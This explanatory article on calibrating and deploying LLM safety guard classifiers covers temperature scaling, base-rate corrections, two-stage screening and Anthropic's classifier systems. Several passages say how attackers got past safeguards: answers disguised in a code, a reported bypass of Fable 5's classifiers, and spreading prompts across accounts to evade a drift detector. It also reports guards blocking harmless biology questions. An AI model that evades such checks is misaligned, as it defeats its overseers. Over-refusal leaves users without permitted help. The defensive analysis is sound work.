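Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, these ratings were better calibrated than the token probabilities, with ECEs between 4.0% and 18.9%. They were worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, partly because a ten-point scale is coarse.

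### Guards that reason before they answer

Reasoning before labeling can make a guard more accurate but its scores less informative. The reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the label's probability can be close to 0 or 1 even in a doubtful case.

If every score were 0 or 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) would equal the error rate, and recalibration could not show which labels are doubtful. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging their scores may not help much either. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that a new chain changed only 2.5% of a 3-billion-parameter guard's labels on text and 7.8% on images.

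*Safety-Flag* reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, had an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 36.8% for the original. Its accuracy was also higher, at 81.5% compared with 53.6%. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 92% with reasoning and 90% without, so the lower ECE came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

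*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that in safety and hallucination detection, reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce recall at the low false-positive rates that matter most in practice. One cause could be that scores bunch at the extremes, since a threshold can't separate items with the same score.

### Temperature scaling

The most common repair, temperature scaling, divides the difference between the two label logits by a constant T before converting it to a score. Developers choose T to minimise log loss on labelled examples. Without scaling, a difference of 4 gives a score of 0.982. With T = 2, the difference becomes 2 and the score falls to 0.881. The formula is the same as for sampling temperature, but here it changes only the reported score.

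Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of the items and never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a wrong label. If only 30% of the items scored 0.7 are unsafe, no temperature will lower their score to 0.3.

Temperature scaling works well when the labelled examples resemble the items the guard will score. Hu fitted one temperature, T, per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Over 20 random splits, this reduced the six general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5%. The fitted values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at T = 9 a logit difference of 4 gives a score of only 0.61. Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 11.8% because it still flagged most harmless items.

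The gains were far smaller when Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied it to every other dataset. For answers, the ECE of eight guards fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The ECE of MD-Judge, which hadn't been overconfident, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. For prompts, the largest improvement was 2.2 points. In a further test, fitting T on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better than fitting it on XSTest.

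Retraining can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to be less sensitive to rewording that preserves meaning. This reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models on the BeaverTails dataset by 35% to 40%, but the ECE was still about 23% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 26% for the smaller one.

### Contextual and batch calibration

Two other corrections need no labeled examples. One is contextual calibration, which gives the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. For each real input, it divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the empty input, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

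The first Llama Guard, for example, gives "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt is just a space. If it scores another prompt at 0.40, the correction gives 0.40/0.245 = 1.63 for "unsafe" and 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 for "safe", which rescale to a new score of 0.67. WildGuard gives "safe" 99.5% on a space, so the same correction would raise a score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard would then flag prompts it considered 99% safe because it correctly treats an empty prompt as safe.

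Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards on prompts, a result Liu and colleagues call "impressively effective". But two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so pushing every score towards "unsafe" looks like better calibration there. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on those two but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset. Judging by the published figures, the method helped only two of the six guards, the first Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis-Guard, on the five datasets that mix safe and unsafe prompts. On answers, it raised the ECE of seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's nearly tripled to 33.3%.

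Batch calibration divides each class's probability by that class's average over a batch of real, unlabelled items. This removes information when most of the batch belongs to one class. If every prompt in a batch is unsafe and the average score is 0.9, a prompt with that score ends up at 0.5. The method raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. On ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is safe, it would raise the scores of harmless prompts. If the average score were 0.02, a prompt with that score would also move to 0.5.

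### Correcting for the base rate

A score calibrated on a benchmark can be far too high on live traffic, even if the guard treats each text in exactly the same way. Benchmarks are often about half unsafe, while unsafe items may be rare in use. The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

new odds = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in traffic / base-rate odds in the benchmark)

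A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is unsafe. In a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. If one item in 10,000 is unsafe in the traffic, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999. The odds that an item scored 0.9 is unsafe then fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

| Share of items that are unsafe | What a benchmark score of 0.9 means |
|---|---|
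| 50% | 90% |
| 12.7% (ToxicChat) | 57% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% |

The ToxicChat row helps explain why calibration varies so much between datasets. If two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions, a fixed score can't be calibrated for both. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because it multiplies every logit by a constant, whereas a change of base rate adds a constant to every logit. LLaDA-Guard's formula also assumes equal shares of safe and unsafe text, although an operator can add the logarithm of the real base-rate odds to s.

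At a base rate of one unsafe item in 10,000, an item's benchmark score must exceed 0.9999 for it to be more likely unsafe than safe. No ordinary benchmark is large enough to check such a score. By the 3/n rule, confirming that fewer than one in 10,000 items scoring this high is safe would take about 30,000 of them, and *Safety-Flag* has 1,400 items in total.

The correction assumes that safe and unsafe texts in the traffic resemble those in the benchmark. Many benchmarks include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while most live prompts are about recipes, emails and code, which a guard should rarely score at 0.9. So the true probability that a live item with that score is unsafe could be well above 0.09%. Labeling a few hundred live items with scores near 0.9 and counting the unsafe ones would check this directly. If none of 200 is unsafe, the probability for such items is below about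 1.5% with 95% confidence.

### Guarantees for model judges

Testing a judge on a sample gives only an estimate of its error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives an upper limit on the error over all future answers from the same source, without holding back any labelled data from training.

The method limits overfitting by compressing the changes a developer makes when adapting a guard to a new policy. A few dozen bits can't store the labels of thousands of training examples. Lamb and colleagues freeze the guard, train as few as one number per layer, and round each number to two bits. For Llama Guard 3's 32 layers, this takes 64 bits, plus 16 for a scale that all the layers share. A separate scale for each layer would raise the total from 80 bits to 576.

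With n examples, an observed error rate r and a true error rate R, the limit is the largest R that satisfies:

r · log(r/R) + (1 − r) · log((1 − r)/(1 − R)) ≤ [K + log((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)] / n

K is roughly the number of bits times log 2. The left side measures how far R is from r, so a shorter description or a larger sample gives a tighter limit. Suppose a judge misclassifies 15% of 10,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is at most 19.6% for an 80-bit adaptation and at most 27.1% for a 576-bit one.

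Lamb and colleagues tested five guards on four benchmarks, with limits for both the error rate and the Brier score. The shared scale gave the tightest limits in all 40 combinations. A limit on the Brier score also limits calibration error, but only loosely. ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, so a guaranteed Brier score of at most 0.10 still allows an ECE of up to 32%.

The guarantee holds only while the answering model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of user prompts stay the same. It is also an average over all answers, like the coverage of Davidov and colleagues' lower bounds, so the judge may be much less accurate on the rare unsafe ones. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a judge that labels every answer safe has an error rate of 0.1%.

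### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

New jailbreaks violate the assumption that future prompts resemble the tested ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents Persist-3, a method meant to detect when this has happened. It tests whether a stream of attack prompts could have come from any known attack method. It doesn't estimate how harmful a prompt is.

It uses conformal p-values, which compare a new item with a set of earlier ones. For each known attack method, the software measures how far a prompt's hidden state lies from the typical hidden state for that method. It then counts how many of n calibration prompts lie at least as far away:

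p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If only one of 99 calibration prompts is at least as far away as the new one, the p-value is 0.02. When a prompt comes from the known method, the chance that its p-value is 0.02 or less is at most 2%, however the data are distributed.

A single small p-value could occur by chance, so Persist-3 averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known method. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that method and 3.9 if every p-value is 0.02. Persist-3 raises an alarm if the lowest of these averages stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. A switch from one known method to another can cause a false alarm at first, but prompts from before the switch stop affecting the result after 12 new ones.

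Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but it can keep reacting to old prompts after a switch. Adding either version to an existing jailbreak defence increased detection of originally successful attacks by 7 to 10 percentage points.

An alarm shows that earlier calibration may no longer apply, but it doesn't supply new scores. The setup also assumes that attack prompts arrive together in one stream. An operator would first have to separate attack prompts from harmless traffic. An attacker who sends one prompt from each of many accounts might never fill the ten-prompt window.

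### Policy labels and model behaviour

Calibration refers to a particular label. Liu, Lek and Hu checked guards against labels for whether a prompt or answer is harmful. A prompt score calibrated to such labels can still be a poor estimate of query risk.

In Mishra and colleagues' full dataset, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were labeled harmful. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the prompt labels would have an average score of 0.53. If those scores were used to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, their ECE would be at least 49%, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall frequency. Temperature scaling on prompt labels would not reduce this error. ProbGuard's low calibration error, by contrast, was measured against continuations sampled from the answering model.

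A tester can check calibration to query risk with one answer per prompt. If 1,000 prompts each have an estimated risk of 0.05, about 50 of the answers should be unsafe if the estimates are right. This tests only the group's average risk, because about 50 answers would also be unsafe if half the prompts had a risk of 0.10 and the others had none. Small risks still need large samples. Among 10,000 prompts with a risk of 0.001, about ten answers should be unsafe, but chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time.

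The results also go out of date sooner. The tester must sample new answers whenever the system prompt or model version changes, while the calibration of a prompt harmfulness score to its policy changes only if the policy or the mix of prompts changes.

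## From a score to a decision

An operator can use a calibrated score to estimate the chance that an answer is unsafe, say 2%. Whether to block the answer also depends on how the harm of letting an unsafe answer through compares with the harm of blocking a safe one, and on what else the operator could do with the request.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that an answer is unsafe, C_miss the cost of letting an unsafe answer through, and C_block the cost of blocking a safe one. Letting the answer through costs p · C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is cheaper when:

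p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_block, so p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a wrong block counts as one unit of harm and a miss counts as 99, the threshold for blocking is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. At p = 0.02, letting the answer through causes 1.98 units of harm on average and blocking it causes 0.98, so the operator should block it. At p = 0.005, the figures are 0.495 and 0.995, so the operator should let it through.

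The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that ratio differs between harms. With the severities assumed earlier for bomb instructions (1,000) and a slur in a joke (5), the thresholds are about 0.001 and 0.17. An operator who uses one threshold for every category treats all harms as equally bad.

The harm from a wrong block also varies. If a model refuses the bomb request 999 times in 1,000, nearly all the safe answers a block would suppress are refusals, so the user loses almost nothing and blocking makes sense even at a very low p. But a wrong block on a nurse's question about overdose thresholds withholds a useful answer.

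The formula also requires p, the probability of the event that causes the damage. If that event is an unsafe answer reaching the user, p is the query risk before the model answers and a calibrated response harmfulness score afterwards. A prompt harmfulness score can differ greatly from both.

Poor calibration puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the earlier example, half the benchmark items were unsafe, compared with one in 10,000 items in traffic. An answer in traffic with a true probability of 0.01 of being unsafe would therefore get a benchmark score of about 0.99. An operator who set the threshold at 0.01 on the uncorrected score would block answers with a true risk as low as about one in a million.

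### Fixing the false-positive rate

Operators without calibrated scores can instead choose a false alarm rate they will tolerate. They score a large sample of harmless traffic and set the threshold so that it flags that share of the sample. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 harmless conversations, they would set the threshold just below the 100th highest score.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers set their classifiers' thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, two systems tuned to that target refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, so the rate on a reference set is only a rough guide to the rate in production.

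A fixed rate still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a wrong block, even if nobody has made that judgement deliberately. If one in 50 items scoring at the threshold is unsafe, the operator is acting as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a wrong block. The operator could estimate this ratio by labelling a sample of items near the threshold, then decide whether it seems reasonable.

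The threshold also stays the same when it should change. If attacks became ten times as common, the share of unsafe items at the same score would rise from 2% to about 17%. Under the cost formula, the operator should then block items with lower scores, but the false-positive rate on harmless traffic would stay the same, so it would not reveal the need for a lower threshold.

### Actions other than blocking

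Refusal is the most expensive action for a harmless user, and operators have several others:

- Answer normally.
- Answer with added care. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* proposes a lightweight classifier that picks out unsafe prompts and a "safe" model that answers only those. Other prompts still get the ordinary model, so its performance on them doesn't suffer.
- Pass the exchange to a stronger check. This costs computing power and perhaps a short delay, but a harmless user may never notice.
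- Send the request to a less capable model. A harmless user gets a possibly weaker answer, and an attacker gets help from a model that can do less damage.
- Refuse.
- Review the exchange later. This comes too late to stop the answer, but it can lead the operator to close an account or correct a classifier.

A milder action justifies a lower threshold. Suppose a miss still costs 99 units and a wrong refusal one. Sending a safe request to a weaker model costs 0.2 units, and an unsafe request does a tenth as much damage there. The expected costs are:

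- answer: 99p
- weaker model: 0.2 · (1 − p) + 9.9p
- refuse: 1 − p

Answering has the lowest expected loss up to a p of about 0.002, using the weaker model has the lowest from there to about 0.075, and refusing has the lowest above that. If the operator could only answer or refuse, it would answer everything below 0.01. Adding the weaker model leads it to intervene at about a fifth of that risk, which affects more harmless users but inconveniences each of them less.

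### Two-stage screening

A classifier that uses little compute can check every exchange and pass only the ones it flags to a stronger classifier that uses more. This works best when unsafe exchanges are rare. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that used little compute quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

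In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 are unsafe. Stage one flags 98% of the unsafe exchanges and 5% of the safe ones. Stage two confirms 95% of the unsafe exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe exchanges | Safe exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| In the traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by stage one | 98 | 49,995 |
| Confirmed by stage two and blocked | about 93 | about 250 |

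Stage two checks only 5% of the traffic, and about 27% of the blocks are correct. If it checked all the traffic at the same error rates, it would catch 95 unsafe exchanges and wrongly block about 5,000 safe ones.

If a miss counts as 99 units of loss and a wrong block as one, the total loss is about 930 units with both stages and 5,500 with stage two alone. With no screening, it is 9,900. Blocking everything that stage one flags would bring the loss to about 50,000 units, five times the loss with no screening. A classifier can therefore work well as a first stage even if it is useless for blocking on its own.

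The figure of 250 wrong blocks assumes that stage two clears 99.5% of the safe exchanges it receives, all of which stage one has already flagged. Suppose instead that the 0.5% error rate comes from a test on ordinary traffic, and that stage one also flags every safe exchange that stage two would wrongly flag. The 49,995 safe exchanges that reach stage two then include all 5,000 or so of these, and stage two blocks them all, 20 times as many as in the table. The system still saves computing power, but it blocks no fewer safe exchanges than stage two would alone.

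Shared mistakes on unsafe exchanges have the opposite effect. If the two exchanges that stage one misses are among the five that stage two would miss anyway, the system catches 95 instead of 93. An unsafe exchange reaches the user if either stage misses it, so the fewest get through when both stages miss the same ones. For the same reason, an attacker who reliably fools the first stage never faces the second.

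### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers screened prompts and answers separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some attackers got past it by having the model disguise its answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic therefore switched to a single classifier that reads both together, which was more robust but cost 50% more to run than its own version of the older design.

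Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by splitting classification into two stages. In their first version, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to one roughly three times its size. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small one takes about 0.33 and the large one adds 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so it was the obvious part to replace.

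The final version uses an activation probe as its first stage, which takes almost no compute. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the total compute is about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier total.

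Training the probe was less simple, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. If half the exchanges with the same harmless opening later turn harmful, an ordinary loss would push the opening's score to 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They then weight each position in the loss by the exponential of this average z:

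w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all scored positions s

A position with an average of 2 gets about 55 times the weight of one with an average of −2. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, even if the exchange turns harmful later. The weighting also means the score isn't an estimate of how likely the exchange is to end badly, which is one reason to set its threshold by a refusal rate rather than the cost formula.

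The probe's score still counts after an exchange reaches the second stage. The final score combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.8. A confident classifier can thus overrule a mildly suspicious probe.

Combining the probe and the large classifier helps only if they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers, the probe's rank correlation with the large classifier was lower than the small classifier's. But the number of wrong blocks depends on agreement about harmless exchanges, which this comparison doesn't measure. The production figures are more useful here. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated traffic.

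The table compares four systems. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid them for successful attacks. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative compute cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
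|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models.

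The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, and their version refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, and some of those presumably deserved a refusal.

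The evidence for greater robustness is even weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through. No participant found a single attack that worked on all eight questions against either two-stage system. But experts outside the paid programme did find such attacks against the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

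The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users get refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. When the refusal rate is 0.05% across all users, the rate for chemists can be much higher.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced that problem on a larger scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had previously limited models this capable to a small number of organisations. Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers to detect three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the system told the user and sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

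Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Its reasoning resembles the cost formula. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that harmful work can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

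The fallback rate could average below 5% of sessions even if nearly every biology question triggered it. If 4% of sessions involved biology or chemistry and all of them triggered the fallback, along with 0.5% of other sessions, the total would be about 4.5%. The under-5% figure also includes some correct fallbacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++ because that figure counts refused queries, not sessions sent to another model.

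*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small private test, gives anecdotal evidence of what users experienced. It put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, and the classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was run at a single point in time with only 15 questions per subject, so the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance. The biology blocks are what one would expect from Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries, though the test's write-up describes them as a misfire.

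*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. When prompts are sent to Opus 4.8, the benchmark score reflects a mixture of two models. Developers can tell some of these cases apart because Anthropic's programming interface labels a classifier's block differently from a refusal by the model itself.

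Fable 5 soon became unavailable for a different reason. According to Kilo, a maker of coding tools, Amazon researchers reported bypassing the safeguards and getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government ordered Anthropic to take it offline. The safeguards were cautious even with harmless requests, but this did not prevent the bypass. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier.

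In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold would have been a quicker way to reduce false alarms, but it would also have let more dangerous requests through. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no recall figure for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much the change reduced safety.

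Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology research. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. C_block also includes lost customers. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

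Fallback can also be more disruptive than a single weaker answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. After that, the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a block pauses the conversation.

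Anthropic also applies different safeguards to different users. Vetted cybersecurity organisations can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic announced a similar programme for biologists. The threshold formula supports such exceptions. Suppose a request has a 2% chance of leading to harm if it comes from the general public and a 0.01% chance if it comes from a vetted researcher. Wrongly blocking it loses one unit for a member of the public and ten for the researcher, and answering a harmful request loses 99 units in either case. The threshold for blocking is then 1% for the public and about 9% for the researcher, so the operator should block the request from the public and answer it for the researcher.

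## Scoring prompts compared with judging only finished answers

An operator can score the prompt and act before the model writes anything, or let the model finish and judge only the answer. Scoring the prompt can stop an unsafe answer before the model generates it, but the operator has to rely on a prediction of what the model will do. Judging the finished answer avoids the need to predict, but by then any unsafe text already exists and the operator has paid to generate it. Which check stops more unsafe answers depends mainly on which prompts produce them.

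### Advantages of scoring the prompt

If the operator blocks a prompt, the model never writes the unsafe text, so nobody can leak it and no software can act on it. This matters most for agents, which are models that run commands or send messages while they work, because they may do damage before a judge reads the final answer.

Blocking early also avoids a delay. If the judge needs the whole answer, the operator must either hold the text back or show it and perhaps withdraw it later. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate, and if the text is held back, the user sees nothing until then. Guards that score an answer while the model writes it avoid most of this wait.

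Blocking harmful prompts before the model answers usually saves little computation. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect filter prevents only 0.1% of answers, many of which would have been short refusals. The operator still has to run the filter on every prompt. The saving becomes large only when harmful prompts make up much of the traffic, as in an attack.

A prompt score can also determine which answers are checked more closely. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a Python program of about 200 lines that searches each prompt for text patterns typical of jailbreaks, harmful intent and ten categories of harm, then combines the matches into a risk score from 0 to 4. A harmless phrase such as "kill a process" lowers the score, unless the prompt also looks like a jailbreak. If the score reaches a threshold and the model replies with numbered steps, code or quantities, the program replaces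 the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative. It does not change the model's own refusals.

Checking only the answers to prompts with high risk scores reduces false alarms, but it misses unsafe answers to prompts that scored low. For example, if a request for a joke scored low and the answer contained a slur, the joke would go straight to the user.

### Advantages of judging the answer

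A judge that reads the answer can clear a harmless exchange on a sensitive topic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. The answer would presumably have been textbook biology, which would have given a judge no reason to intervene. Fable 5 soon answered the question normally.

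*Safe responses matter* (2026) tries to reduce such errors in models that accept images as well as text. Like an activation probe, its detector, OutGuard, uses the model's hidden states, with a classifier trained on each layer. The training labels come from language models that judged the generated text, not the user's prompt. OutGuard releases an answer if more than half of the classifiers label it safe.

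*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence for agents, runs its final check just before the answer reaches the user, so it may block a bad answer even if an attack has influenced the model. The check also looks for confidential information and for claims to abilities the agent doesn't have, which a prompt score can't find because the faults are in the answer. The same language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, checks both prompts and answers. That makes the system easier to maintain, but the two checks may miss the same problems.

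An early score goes out of date in a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) finds that safe behaviour on the first turn does not reliably predict what a model does later under continued pressure. The pattern was consistent across random seeds. A judge that reads each new answer doesn't have to predict later behaviour from the first turn.

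### A million prompts

Suppose users send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model answers 5% of the harmful prompts unsafely, which gives 50 unsafe answers. It also answers one in 10,000 of the other 999,000 prompts unsafely, which adds about 100 more.

A perfect filter for harmful prompts stops the 50 harmful answers that come from those prompts, but none of the 100 that come from other prompts. A judge of finished answers with 90% recall stops about 135 of the 150. The filter also blocks 950 harmful prompts that the model would have handled safely, mostly by refusing.

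The order can reverse if the traffic, the model or the judge changes:

| Case | Unsafe answers | Stopped by the perfect filter | Stopped by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 150 | 50 | 135 |
| Harmful prompts get unsafe answers 95% of the time | 1,050 | 950 | 945 |
| 20,000 of the prompts are harmful | 1,098 | 1,000 | 988 |
| Other prompts get unsafe answers once in 1,000,000 times | 51 | 50 | 46 |
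| The judge's recall is 30% | 150 | 50 | 45 |

All of these cases follow from one inequality. Let s be the share of unsafe answers that follow harmful prompts, r_f the share of those answers that the filter prevents, and r_j the judge's recall. The filter stops more unsafe answers when:

r_f · s > r_j

In the first row, s is one third, so even a perfect filter stops fewer unsafe answers than any judge with a recall above 33%. A perfect filter stops more than a judge with 90% recall only if more than 90% of unsafe answers follow harmful prompts. A filter that prevents less than 90% of the unsafe answers that follow harmful prompts can't stop more than that judge, because s is never above 1. In Hu and colleagues' Microsoft data, s was 77%, even though the annotators had written many of the prompts to be harmful.

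Counting unsafe answers treats a slur in a joke and a set of bomb instructions as equal. If an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt does w times as much damage as one to a harmless-looking prompt, the perfect filter prevents 50w units of harm and the judge prevents 0.9 × (50w + 100). The filter prevents more harm when w is above 18. With the severities assumed earlier, 1,000 and 5, w is 200, well above that threshold. The Microsoft answers also support the filter, since every answer labelled high followed a harmful prompt. This favours prompt scoring for weapons and other extreme harms, provided the filter is close to perfect on them.

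False alarms can also reverse the order. Suppose a miss does 99 units of harm, a wrong block does one, and blocking a harmful prompt that the model would have refused does none. The perfect filter misses about 100 unsafe answers, which do about 9,900 units of harm. The judge misses 15, which do about 1,500 units, and adds one unit for every safe answer it blocks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, wrong blocks add about 1,000 units, and the judge is far better than the filter. Above about 0.84%, the judge is worse. At 5%, which would be a respectable rate on a benchmark, wrong blocks alone do about 50,000 units of harm, compared with 15,000 from having no check.

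Using both checks stops 140 unsafe answers, only five more than the judge alone. The filter helps more when a jailbreak works. If the model answers 95% of harmful prompts unsafely, the judge alone misses 105 unsafe answers, while both checks together miss ten. Real filters do worse on jailbreaks than this example assumes, and their scores on them are also poorly calibrated.

### Tests on the same exchanges

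Mishra and colleagues' study comes closest to making this comparison on real answers. WildGuard did little better than chance when it read only the prompt, but it caught most of the harmful answers when it also read the answers. However, the test favours reading the answer, because its labels describe the answer. An operator trying to find users with harmful intentions would naturally label the prompt instead.

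*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) runs the same prompts through three arrangements: the model alone, the model behind a prompt filter called Jev, and the filter plus a selective check on answers. In the third, Jev rejects high-scoring prompts, reviews the answers to prompts with middling scores, and does not review the answers to low-scoring prompts.

Of 720 prompts labelled harmful, the model answered 527 (73.2%) without the prompt filter and 17 (2.4%) with it. The filter also raised refusals of 250 safe prompts from three (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). The safe prompts come from XSTest and are designed to sound dangerous, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

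Jev blocked 698 of the harmful prompts, but the number of answers fell by only 510. The other 188 blocks were presumably unnecessary, because the model alone would have refused those prompts. Some of the 510 prevented answers may also have been harmless, since the study counts whether the model answered, not whether the answer was unsafe. None of the three arrangements judges answers without first filtering prompts, so the study can't show whether checking prompts or answers works better.

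The benefit of a filter depends heavily on the model behind it, because a filter can't add much to a model that already refuses reliably. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, refused 69% of 200 harmful prompts on its own. The SAFESHIELD system, built around the same model, blocked 88%, a gain of 19 percentage points, compared with 71 for Jev. It also blocked 21 of 200 harmless prompts. NeMo Guardrails, an existing toolkit tested with the same model, blocked 52% of the harmful prompts, fewer than the model refused by itself. The Jev and SAFESHIELD studies used different prompts, which may explain some of the difference between their gains.

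Comparing one guard's two modes can also mislead, because the guard may be better trained for one of them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) separates the effect of training from the effect of having different information by giving guards the same text in both modes. The text describes a case that may or may not comply with a rule, and the testers put it where the guard normally receives either a user's prompt or a model's answer.

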